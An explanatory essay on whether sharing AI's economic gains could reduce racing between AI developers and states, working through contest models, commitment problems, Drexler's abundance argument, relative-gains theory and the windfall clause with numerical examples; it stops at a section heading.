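# Can shared prosperity from AI reduce racing between developers and make coordination easier?

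## Why developers race, and how sharing the gains could change that

In an AI race, developers move faster or take less care because others might finish first. The competitors are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and states, chiefly the United States and China. Their goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hurrying may raise the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, including the winner, so a race can leave all the competitors worse off than if they had all gone slower.

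One proposed remedy is shared prosperity, a future in which AI's economic gains reach those who did not win the race as well as those who did. A developer that expects to do well in second place has less reason to gamble on coming first. How much this helps depends on why developers race. They have at least four reasons, and sharing the gains affects some much more than others.

### Four reasons to hurry

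The plainest reason developers race is the prize gap, the difference between what a winner and a loser receive if no catastrophe occurs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies will race when each values second place less than first. The first company to market can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. If it gets there by testing less, its rivals can expect to finish lower, which gives them a reason to test less too. In the worst case, the companies cut safety until winning is barely worth it. Drug companies also gain from speed but mostly avoid cutting safety this way, probably because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. Askell and colleagues also concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers. If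 that holds for AI, the prize gap is small and there is little pressure to race.

A second reason developers race is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a fraction of the added danger, much as a factory bears only a fraction of the harm from its own smoke.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how these two forces combine. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies during the stretch between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making stronger models. Spending more brings it to the end sooner and improves its odds of a commercial prize, but leaves less time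 for safety knowledge to build up. A company accepts one more month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan calls the required amount a hurdle. For an industry acting as one, the hurdle is simply the cost of waiting, *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For one of *N* racing companies it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the fraction of the industry's total value that goes to the winner alone. All the companies, including the winner, split the rest equally. With three companies and half the value going to the winner alone, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, thirty-three times the industry's. The contest for the prize accounts for about 7.5 percentage points of that, and the hazard externality for only half a point.

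The externality still matters, because the two forces multiply. With both at work, the companies put 50% of their computing power into research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Without the contest, they would put in 0.33% and run a 12% risk. Without the externality, the figures are 3.1% and 33%. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every developer, they are 0.06% and 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 75% as an input from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that the modelled companies would put in 50%. If the risk input is 25% instead, the contest explains 44% of the difference between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. Both shares are averages over the order in which Gan removes the two forces.

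Sharing the gains would lower *π*. When Gan cuts the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter and holds *κ* fixed, research falls from 50% to about 8% of computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. That is a large effect for a change that doesn't directly limit anyone's speed. But the term *Nr* remains even at *π* = 0, so companies with nothing left to win from each other would still endanger each other and go faster than a common rule would allow.

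Apart from the money at stake, a government may fear what a rival could do to it after winning the race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), otherwise responsible people might cut corners because they worry that the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. The main formal model of AI racing includes a parameter, called enmity, for how bad a rival's victory would be. A promise of income does little to reduce this fear, and if the rival can convert wealth into power, a deal that enriches both sides may still frighten the one that gains less.

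Distrust also keeps developers racing. A developer might gladly slow down if others did, but keep racing because it expects them to cheat. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust that others will reciprocate, large mutual gains from safe development, little harm to those who cooperate while others cheat, little advantage from cheating, and large losses for everybody if things go wrong. One of its examples is lead-free solder. Electronics makers had to adopt it to sell in the European Union, so they had little to fear there from a competitor that refused. Sharing the gains from AI helps mainly with the third and fourth conditions, because a developer that cooperates and loses is hurt less, and one that cheats gains less. It doesn't let developers check whether a rival has slowed down.

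### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the options by stage of production: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. To judge their effects on a race, it helps to divide them slightly further, into money, access to products, ownership, technical knowledge and control.

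Money is the most flexible thing to share, since recipients can spend it on whatever they need. But governments have a poor record of giving it. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Cheaper access to products can be worth a lot. At the start of 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. But a provider that runs the system on its own computers can cut a customer off at any time. Ownership means a stake in the companies themselves. Dennis and colleagues describe a public body that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pass on the dividends, so that payments would grow with the industry. Technical knowledge covers training methods and data. In practice, it has to be shared along with chips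 and skilled people, because each is of limited use without the others. Control means a say in what the leading developer builds or releases, ranging from a seat on an advisory body to a veto.

Benefit sharing gives others money, products, access or ownership without much changing who holds power. Power sharing gives them capabilities or control that change their strength relative to the giver. A government shares a benefit when it lets an ally query a powerful model through a monitored connection, but it shares power when it hands over the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which it cannot take back. The line is blurry because a cash transfer, usually a benefit, can be large and irrevocable enough to pay for a rival AI programme.

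Most writing on benefit sharing has little to do with racing. It usually focuses on growth and technological independence in poorer countries, few of which are competing to build the most advanced systems. Sharing can slow a race only if the gains reach those who might otherwise win it, and Dennis and colleagues expect programmes aimed at competing states to face greater political and security obstacles. In the arrangement they outline, a leading state commits to share part of its windfall and some useful technologies. If the recipient believes the commitment, it may do better by cutting its own AI spending than by entering a risky winner-take-all contest.

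The effect of sharing depends heavily on what the leader shares. Drawing on earlier models, Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology can narrow the gap between leader and laggard, and so encourage a state to race when it would otherwise have judged the race hopeless. Gan gets the opposite result for an extreme case. If every company published every finding at once, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger its research added, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The two results are compatible because knowledge that reaches everyone immediately leaves no lead to compete for, while a partial transfer can give a laggard a chance to win. Offering compensation can also encourage racing, since a state that expects payment for slowing down may speed up first to demand more.

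### A divided prize in numbers

A small example shows how dividing a prize changes effort. Two rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each spends what it likes, neither gets its money back, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980. If one rival spends *x* and the other *y*, the first expects to come away with

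*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

A developer gains from spending a little more until the extra expected winnings no longer cover the extra cost. This happens when *V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1, where *V* is the prize, *x* is the developer's spending and *y* is its rival's. The rivals are alike, so *x* = *y*, and each spends *V*/4. With a prize of 100, each spends 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize, but their odds of winning are the same as if they had spent 1 each.

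If the rivals instead agree to split 60 of the 100 equally, whoever wins, and compete for the other 40, the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) shows that with a winner's prize *W* and a loser's prize *L*, each rival spends (*W* − *L*)/4, which is 10 here. Each rival's expected net gain rises from 25 to 40, so both should want the deal beforehand. The winner may no longer want it afterwards, because it nets 60 under the deal and would have netted 75 without it.

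Suppose AI makes the prize ten times larger, and the rivals still share 60%. The loser receives 300, three times the entire original prize. But the winner receives 700, so the gap grows to 400 and each rival spends 100. To bring spending back down to 25, they would have to share 90%, which gives the winner 550 and the loser 450. To bring it down to 10, they would have to share 96%. In general, if the rivals share a fraction *s* of a prize *V*, each spends (1 − *s*)*V*/4. Spending rises with the size of the prize and falls with the fraction shared, so growth in the prize can outweigh a sharing arrangement that once looked generous.

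The first half of that holds only if racing costs money. In Gan's model, the main risk of racing is that a catastrophe wipes out the company's stake, and a bigger prize makes that stake bigger. The hurdle therefore depends on *π*, the winner's fraction of the total, but not on the size of the total. If everything were ten times larger, the companies would go exactly as fast. So the two models disagree about whether growth makes a race worse, but growth by itself doesn't slow anyone down in either. Both assume that an extra dollar is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, which believers in abundance dispute.

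### Promising to pay later

The examples so far assume that the winner shares the prize as promised. With a prize of 1,000 and 90% of it shared, the leader might ask the laggard to slow down now in return for 450 after the race. If the laggard agrees and the leader wins, the leader holds 1,000 and owes 450 to a rival that has already done its part and may be too far behind to resume the race. The leader would then gain nothing by paying. If no one can make it pay, a sensible laggard expects to receive nothing. The gap between winning and losing is then effectively 1,000 again, and each rival spends 250.

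A promise to share the gains helps less when rivals doubt it, so a modest promise they believe can reduce spending more than a generous one they only half believe. If both rivals see a 50% chance that the winner will pay the generous share, each spends about 138, compared with 100 under a 60% share that neither doubts.

This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. The classic treatment is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why rational states ever fight when war harms both sides and some settlement would leave both better off. Part of his answer concerns shifts in power. A rising state can offer a declining one concessions today, but it cannot bind itself not to use its greater strength tomorrow. In Fearon's model, even conceding everything in the first period may not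 make up for what the rising state will demand in all the later ones. If the expected loss of power is large enough compared with the harm from war, the declining state attacks at once, even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept".

Commitment problems can arise even when nobody is malicious or misinformed. Before the First World War, Russian leaders might sincerely have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where a stronger Russia threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary. The promise would have been worthless, because Austria would have had to tolerate a more assertive Russia once Russia was stronger. A leading AI laboratory or government with good intentions faces the same problem. The laggard has the most bargaining power while it can still catch up, and it gives up that power by slowing down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead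 to war* goes further and concludes that commitment problems create a serious risk of pre-emptive war before any one state develops superintelligence.

People often keep promises because they will need each other again. Fearon points out that this fails when the side that trusts too much may be eliminated, because it could not retaliate. Courts can enforce promises within a country, so two American companies have a better chance of a binding deal than the American and Chinese governments do. Dennis and colleagues observe that robust enforcement is often missing between states, and a recipient that had planned around the promised benefits could end up more dependent than before if the giver withdrew them.

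Fearon offers a solution in principle. A rising state can hand over or limit some of the sources of its new strength, so that it never becomes strong enough to break its word safely. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory allowed its neighbours compensating gains. In AI, the equivalent is for the leading developer to share power with its rivals. The leader can most easily offer future payments or access to its products, but a wary laggard has the least reason to count on these because the leader could later withdraw them. The leader can't take back weights or know-how once the laggard has them, but they also make the laggard a stronger competitor. If the leader pays in advance, it has to trust the laggard not to take the money and keep racing.

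Any attempt to reduce racing by sharing therefore raises three questions. What did the giver share, and did it change who held power? Did the other side have good reason to believe the promise, given what the giver could later get away with? Did anyone slow down or take more care because of the sharing?

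## The argument that abundance makes fighting over shares pointless

The contest models in the last section treat an extra dollar as worth the same to the rich as to the poor. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, thinks this overlooks what AI could change. If AI made the world vastly richer, even a moderate share would give each side most of what it could hope for, and fighting for a bigger share would risk a fortune for little extra benefit. Drexler (2018) first made this case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a London conference, and a 2024 article with the same title refines it. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and a "Paretotopia" is a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

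### From fixed resources to a thousandfold increase

Drexler begins with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources, with the total set at 1. Each actor starts with half, so whatever one gains, the other loses.

If the total grows by 50%, to 1.5, both actors can gain, since an equal split gives each 0.75. But each could gain much more by taking a larger share, so each has reason to fear that the other will try. If one takes 90% of the new total, it holds 1.35 and its rival drops from 0.5 to 0.15. At 3.5% a year, roughly the world economy's usual pace, this growth takes about twelve years, which is already a long time in politics.

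A thousandfold increase would take two centuries at that pace. Drexler expects AI that automates research and production to bring such an increase close enough for people to weigh it in a single decision. An equal split would then give each actor 500. If one took 90%, the other would still get 100, which is 200 times what it started with. Once the total has grown fivefold, an actor left with only 10% is no poorer than when it started.

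Drexler then accounts for diminishing returns by measuring the value of resources by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. On this scale, going from 0.5 to 500 is worth 6.9 units, and going from 500 to 900 adds only 0.6.

The last step is that "greed brings risk". An actor that tries to take 90% of the resources provokes resistance that a fairer proposal would not, and may end up with much less than half. Drexler concludes that each side does best by aiming for a division that the others find reasonably fair. He doesn't deny that dividing the resources remains a zero-sum game. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, stresses that when two states divide a dollar, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other. Drexler claims that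 the difference between a good deal and a bad one becomes too small to fight over.

### How good the odds would have to be

A simple gamble puts numbers on this. Two actors start with 0.5 each, and total resources are about to grow to *Q*. An actor can accept half, *Q*/2, or try to grab 0.9*Q*. If the grab fails, it misses the growth and keeps its original 0.5. With logarithmic utility and a chance *p* of success, the grab pays if

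*p* · ln(0.9*Q*) + (1 − *p*) · ln(0.5) > ln(0.5*Q*)

which simplifies to

*p* > ln *Q* / ln(1.8*Q*)

The table gives the chance of success an actor would need, under different assumptions about what it values and what failure leaves it with.

| What the actor values | What a failed grab leaves | *Q* = 1.5 | *Q* = 10 | *Q* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of its resources | Its original 0.5 | 41% | 80% | 92% |
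| Its resources, with no diminishing returns | Its original 0.5 | 29% | 53% | 56% |
| Only its share of the total | A tenth of the total | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Logarithm of its resources | A tenth of the total | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The first row is Drexler's case, and it supports him. An actor with an even chance of success should grab if resources will grow by 50%, but with thousandfold growth it should share unless it is almost sure to win. Even odds stop being good enough once resources grow by 80%. Without diminishing returns, that takes fivefold growth, and the chance of success needed to justify grabbing never rises above 56%, so a leader who is 60% confident of winning would grab however much resources were about to grow.

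Diminishing returns support the argument less than Drexler's presentation suggests. Under logarithmic utility, going from 50% to 90% of the total, *Q*, is worth ln(0.9*Q*) − ln(0.5*Q*), or ln 1.8, so the gain is the same in a rich world as in a poor one. Abundance does raise the value of the half that the actor could have had safely.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes this in a footnote. Logarithmic utility assigns the same value to the difference between $100,000 and $200,000 a year as to the difference between $100 million and $200 million, but most people living on $100,000 would care far more about the first. Drexler infers that the value of an outcome depends on the person's current position. If he is right, logarithmic utility understates his case. If utility is instead −1 divided by resources, which levels off as wealth grows, the grab at *Q* = 1,000 needs a 99.96% chance of success.

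The same footnote contains a more damaging admission, that a series of small decisions differs from one large one. It takes about seventeen rounds of 50% growth to make the world a thousand times richer. If rivals decide one round at a time, and a failed grab forfeits only that round's growth, the threshold for equal rivals is 41% in each round. The argument therefore works only if decision-makers foresee the whole increase and believe that a grab now would forfeit it. In 2018 Drexler thought that serious policymakers could not discuss such forecasts. He proposed preparing draft agreements through unofficial diplomacy, for use when events discredited the old assumptions.

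The table's last row may matter most for a policy of sharing. If an actor that tries to grab and fails still receives a tenth of the total, growth makes no difference to the threshold, which at *Q* = 1,000 falls from 92% to 73%. Guaranteeing a share to every loser, including those who broke the deal, insures actors against a failed grab, so abundance deters a grab only if the actor attempting it risks losing its share.

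Damage from conflict raises the threshold most when growth is small. If a failed grab leaves the actor with a tenth of what it started with, the threshold doubles to 82% at 50% growth, but rises only from 92% to 94% at thousandfold growth. So an actor with diminishing returns has good reason to share when a fight would be ruinous, even without great abundance. States with nuclear weapons have been in roughly that position for decades, and they still compete.

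### Wants that abundance doesn't satisfy

Some people want to be richer than others, and no amount of growth can give that to everyone. Drexler replies that growth can at least make everyone richer while preserving their rank, so that billionaires could build starships while the poorest had "only" orbital spacecraft. This might reassure people at the top who fear losing their rank, but it offers nothing to those who want to rise, and a race attracts such people. For someone who cares only about rank, the third row of the table applies, and a better-than-even chance of winning is enough to make racing worthwhile at any level of wealth.

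Other values do not have diminishing returns. A person who wants to create as many happy lives as possible, or to spread a religion across the galaxy, may value the millionth unit of resources as much as the first. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists diminishing returns as one of the assumptions that must hold for abundance to reduce conflict. It also describes a possible solution, in which people with different values get different resources. Those who care about family, home and sacred places mostly want resources on or near Earth, while those with boundless ambitions could take the distant galaxies, and each group might get about 99% of what it wants. That could settle disputes between the two, but groups with incompatible boundless ambitions would still want the same galaxies.

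Some prizes are also hard to divide, such as a holy site that two groups claim. The survey notes that the standard answer, a lottery, doesn't specify who would run it or enforce the result. In a footnote to his later article *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler acknowledges that material payoffs may leave out "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil.

Diminishing returns are most plausible for personal consumption. A company that reinvests its profits, or a government that spends its revenue on weapons, may reach them much later.

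### Wealth that a rival can turn into power

Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". The problem extends beyond that desire, because even a state with no wish to dominate may fear a richer rival.

Political scientists have argued over this since the 1980s as the problem of relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) quotes an earlier version of the abundance argument from the scholar Ernst Haas, who thought that Western European governments were moving on from arguing over slices of the pie to "increasing the overall size of the pastry". Grieco was defending realism, the school that explains world politics by the lack of any authority above states to protect them. He argued that optimists about cooperation had misunderstood the obstacle because they focused mostly on the fear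 that partners would cheat, when states also fear that a partner will keep its word and gain more from the deal.

Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the period, made an argument that applies directly to Drexler. In a passage reproduced in the Open University's *Relative gains*, he wrote that two states may refuse to cooperate, however much both would gain, as long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities. *Relative gains* also cautions that a state that comes to depend on another gives it a means of coercion. China and the United States have both long worried about depending on other countries for oil. A country that received its share of AI's benefits through a rival's data centres would have the same worry.

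Snidal (1991), one of two critics who narrowed the realist claim that year, showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. Suppose a deal gives one state 12 and another 8. If they are the only two states, the second falls behind by 4 and may refuse. If three other states are outside the deal, the second state's four rivals gain 3 on average, so signing puts it 5 ahead of the average rival. A state that refuses every unequal deal falls behind those that accept them.

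Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why states worry about relative gains. The states in his model want only their own prosperity. They still act as if relative gains mattered when an attacker would lose so little by fighting that a richer rival might use its advantage to attack. When fighting would bring losses too great to be worthwhile, the worry fades and they can cooperate. The two schools then disagree mainly about the circumstances states face, and much less about what states want.

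Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though useful, left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof, without the assumptions Grieco disliked, that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. Even if Snidal is right, his result gives little reason for optimism about the AI race between states, which has two main competitors. It is more encouraging about companies, which are more numerous and cannot lawfully attack one another.

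Powell's result is the more useful test of Drexler's argument. It implies that promises of wealth will work between states where wealth can't easily be turned into a means of attack, and AI's gains seem unlikely to meet that condition. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) considers disputes over things such as territory, which make their owner stronger in the next dispute. Computing power does the same, so a state that accepts 40% of it now may have to accept 30% next time. The gamble in the table assumes that an actor that takes its half can keep it. If it can't, sharing is also a gamble.

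### Can defence be made stable?

Drexler answers that AI could let a state see its neighbour grow far richer without fearing an attack. He builds on Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis argued that it eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Drexler expects advanced AI to create both conditions. It could design and build defensive systems in huge numbers, and develop ways to inspect them that show rivals what they need to know without exposing other secrets.

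*Coercive Cooperation* assigns illustrative payoffs to two great powers choosing between defence and domination. If both settle for defence, each gets 95. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both pursue domination, each faces an uncertain result between those extremes. The small gap between 95 and 100 illustrates the abundance argument, because it makes fighting look absurd. A state choosing between a secure 95 and an all-or-nothing contest would need a more than 97.5% chance of winning to prefer the contest.

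But on these payoffs alone, a state does better by seeking domination. If its rival settles for defence, it gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If its rival seeks domination, it at least has a chance of winning by doing the same, while cooperating gets it −100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Snidal found relative gains most harmful between two actors in this kind of situation. Abundance reduces the gain from defecting against a cooperative rival to 5 points, but a state that cooperates still stands to lose 195 if its rival seeks domination. Only a defence that works even against a rival bent on domination removes that fear, so the whole argument depends on stable defence, at least between states.

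The evidence for it is thin. The 2024 article leaves the subject for further study, and *Coercive Cooperation* relies on what it calls a truism, that well-placed advanced AI "can thwart anything". Its example is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop engineered pandemics, and it grants that surveillance on this scale suggests dystopian possibilities. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) adds a reason for doubt. In his model, two states can agree to arm less, but only up to the point where one of them would do better by attacking. Arms bought purely for deterrence also make peace more expensive, and so less attractive relative to war. Cheap AI-built defences might ease both problems, but each state has to plan without them until they exist.

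### Before the abundance arrives

Developers are racing to build the same systems that would make defence stable and the world rich. The argument describes a good outcome, but developers have to decide how fast to go before they reach it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds no good answer in the literature it covers to what would prevent a "last scramble" for position in the meantime. If early leaders can lock in their advantages, the prospect of abundance might even make the scramble worse.

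Drexler's best reply is that nobody can be confident of winning. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* stresses that AI's eventual productive power is easier to foresee than who will develop what, when and in which order. Few developers could honestly claim the 92% chance of winning that the gamble requires. But developers act on the chance they think they have, so two rivals who each put their own chance at 95% will both race, even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

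A laggard that accepts all of Drexler's reasoning still needs an offer of a share and a reason to believe that offer. Carl Shulman, who researches advanced AI, and Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, discuss a state that is behind in AI and is considering a deal on safety standards and shared proceeds. Shulman thinks this is one of the hardest cases. The laggard has little ability to judge the leader's systems, and the leader will hesitate to hand over the trained model because its bargaining power comes from the model.

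Shulman would most like an international agreement on the pace of progress, in force around when AI takes over AI research. Having six months for safety work at that stage instead of two could make an enormous difference. Failing that, he would prefer a race between large international blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to take the extra months. He ranks a close race among companies last. In this ranking, a limit on speed comes before any arrangement about money, and a large lead is valuable because it leaves time for safety work. Sharing technology with a laggard could shrink that lead.

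He suggests a partial remedy for the laggard's ignorance. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so the laggard's weaker AI could cross-examine the leader's stronger one under rules that make lies hard to sustain. That might help the laggard learn what the leader has built and whether it is following the agreed standards. The laggard would still depend on the leader to pay its share after winning.

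## The windfall clause: promising to give away extreme profits

A laggard has more reason to trust a leader's promise if the leader made it in a binding contract before anyone knew who would win. The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, under which an AI company agrees to give away a set share of its profits if they become enormous. It comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

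### What a signatory would owe

The clause measures a company's annual profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Profits above 1% of that total count as a windfall. The proposed rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profits within its range.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of those profits the company gives away |
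|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about 10% of those profits. In the report's main example, set in 2060, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a world economy of $268 trillion and owes $488 billion for the year. When the report appeared, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits above the 0.1% threshold. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output in 2018, and O'Keefe's team found no company in history that had reached 1%.

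The 1% rate would raise little money, but its legal purpose is to make it harder for a company that has made small payments for years to argue, once it owes billions, that it never meant the contract to bind it. The other parties to the contract are "distributors", organizations that would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

Directors of American companies must act in the company's interests, which seems to rule out giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, reply that courts judge such a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion example by 2060 and would then pay $488 billion a year forever. With future costs discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs about $650 million today, roughly 60% more than the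 largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The paper compares this to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for running a small company but eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion.

This defence gets weaker as success becomes more likely. If the company's chance of a windfall is 10%, the same promise costs $6.5 billion. A company that waits until a windfall is more likely will therefore find it harder to justify the clause to shareholders.

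The report's main aims for the clause were to support people who lose their jobs to AI, limit inequality, steady society during rapid change and strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. Companies would sign to gain goodwill, recruit more easily and lower the risk that governments would regulate them harshly or seize their assets. Reducing racing was not a main aim, though the 2019 paper does suggest, in one sentence, that distributing the benefits internationally could reduce hostile competition for them.

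### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the main formal model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

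A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to the laggard and losing is worth 0.3, so it cuts its safety and wins. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the laggard would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth slightly less than the 0.2 it gets by losing, so it has no reason to try. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.4.

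In general, with a lead of Δ, the winner's safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the more capable team wins, as it would have done if both had been careful, but the laggard's readiness to cut corners leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

According to the formula, a bigger lead and lower enmity both make the race safer. Having fewer teams also helps when capabilities are public, because the runner-up is then usually further behind. Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. This is because a leader has more reason to cut corners when it can see a rival close behind.

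### Adding the pledge

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge that the winner will give a fraction *τ* of the prize to good causes. What the paper calls donation enmity, written here as *d*, measures how little a company values money given to those causes. When *d* is 0, a company values donated money as much as money it keeps, and when *d* is 1, donated money is worth nothing to it.

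If no disaster occurs, the winner now gets 1 − *τd* and the loser gets (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) + *τ*(1 − *d*). The prize gap is the difference between them, which simplifies to (1 − *τ*)*e*. Pledging half the windfall therefore halves the gap. The laggard has less reason to undercut the leader, and the leader can afford more safety:

*s* = Δ(1 − *τd*) / ((1 − *τ*)*e*)

again up to a maximum of 1. Take the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, with half the windfall pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2. Safety is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.25, or 0.72, up from 0.40. A safe win is worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.65 to the loser. Multiplying each by the 72% chance of avoiding disaster gives the winner 0.65, up from 0.40, and the loser 0.47, up from 0.20. The winner gives away half its profits and still comes out ahead, because it is nearly twice as likely to live to enjoy the rest.

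| Share of windfall pledged | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In this example, a pledge of 65% is just enough for full safety, and it is also the pledge the leader likes best. Anything more costs the leader money without making the race any safer.

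The original brackets require much less. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about 10% of them, which raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. If its profits equaled 10% of world output, it would give away 18%, and safety would still reach only 0.47. To change the race, a clause would have to be several times more demanding than the one in the report.

The laggard also receives no money under the clause. It gains only because it likes the causes, and in the example it likes them a great deal, valuing donated money at 80% of what the same money would be worth to it as the winner. A company that cares only about its own profits has a donation enmity near 1. The formula then gives a safety level of 0.40, the same as without the clause, while the winner's payoff falls to 0.20. The result therefore depends on who chooses the causes, as Bova and colleagues recognize.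 Companies would value the donations most if they chose the causes themselves, but O'Keefe's team wanted the public to see the spending as fair and legitimate.

### When companies would sign

Bova and colleagues call a windfall clause early if companies sign it before they know who is ahead, and late if they sign it once everyone's capability is public.

In their standard scenario for an early clause, two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a clause, each company's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both pledge the whole windfall, the race becomes completely safe and each gets 1 − *d*, where *d* is donation enmity. Signing is therefore worthwhile if *d* is below about 0.4.

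The clause is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, each expects only 0.33 without a clause, so all five gain from signing at any donation enmity up to 0.67. That limit is higher than their enmity towards each other, so they might sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than see it go to the chosen causes. A company in a very dangerous race loses little by promising away its winnings, because it probably won't have any. Higher enmity between companies and more closely matched capabilities also make the clause more attractive. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to win signatures, because the talks could fail and the added danger would remain.

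An early clause has to cover the whole windfall to guarantee safety, because the companies might turn out to be almost level. A late clause can be sized to the actual lead, as the 65% pledge is in the example. A leader that would otherwise choose a safety level of *s* gains from a suitable late clause if donation enmity is no more than 1/(1 + *s*), which is 0.71 here. But when companies care less about the causes, a small initial pledge can leave the leader worse off. At a donation enmity of 0.6, a 30% pledge lowers the leader's payoff from 0.40 to 0.38, while a 79% pledge raises it to 0.53.

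Since late clauses are usually easier to agree on than early ones, the paper concludes that companies that sign early will have no incentive to leave during the race. But its own formulas suggest that a leader well ahead would gain by leaving. In the standard two-company case, the lead has a 56% chance of exceeding 0.5. The leader can then be fully safe without a clause, and would rather keep its profits. With the whole windfall pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader would gain from leaving 64% of the time. Safety would suffer little, because a leader this far ahead has little or no need to cut corners, but the people who expected the donations would receive none of them.

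### How much depends on the assumptions

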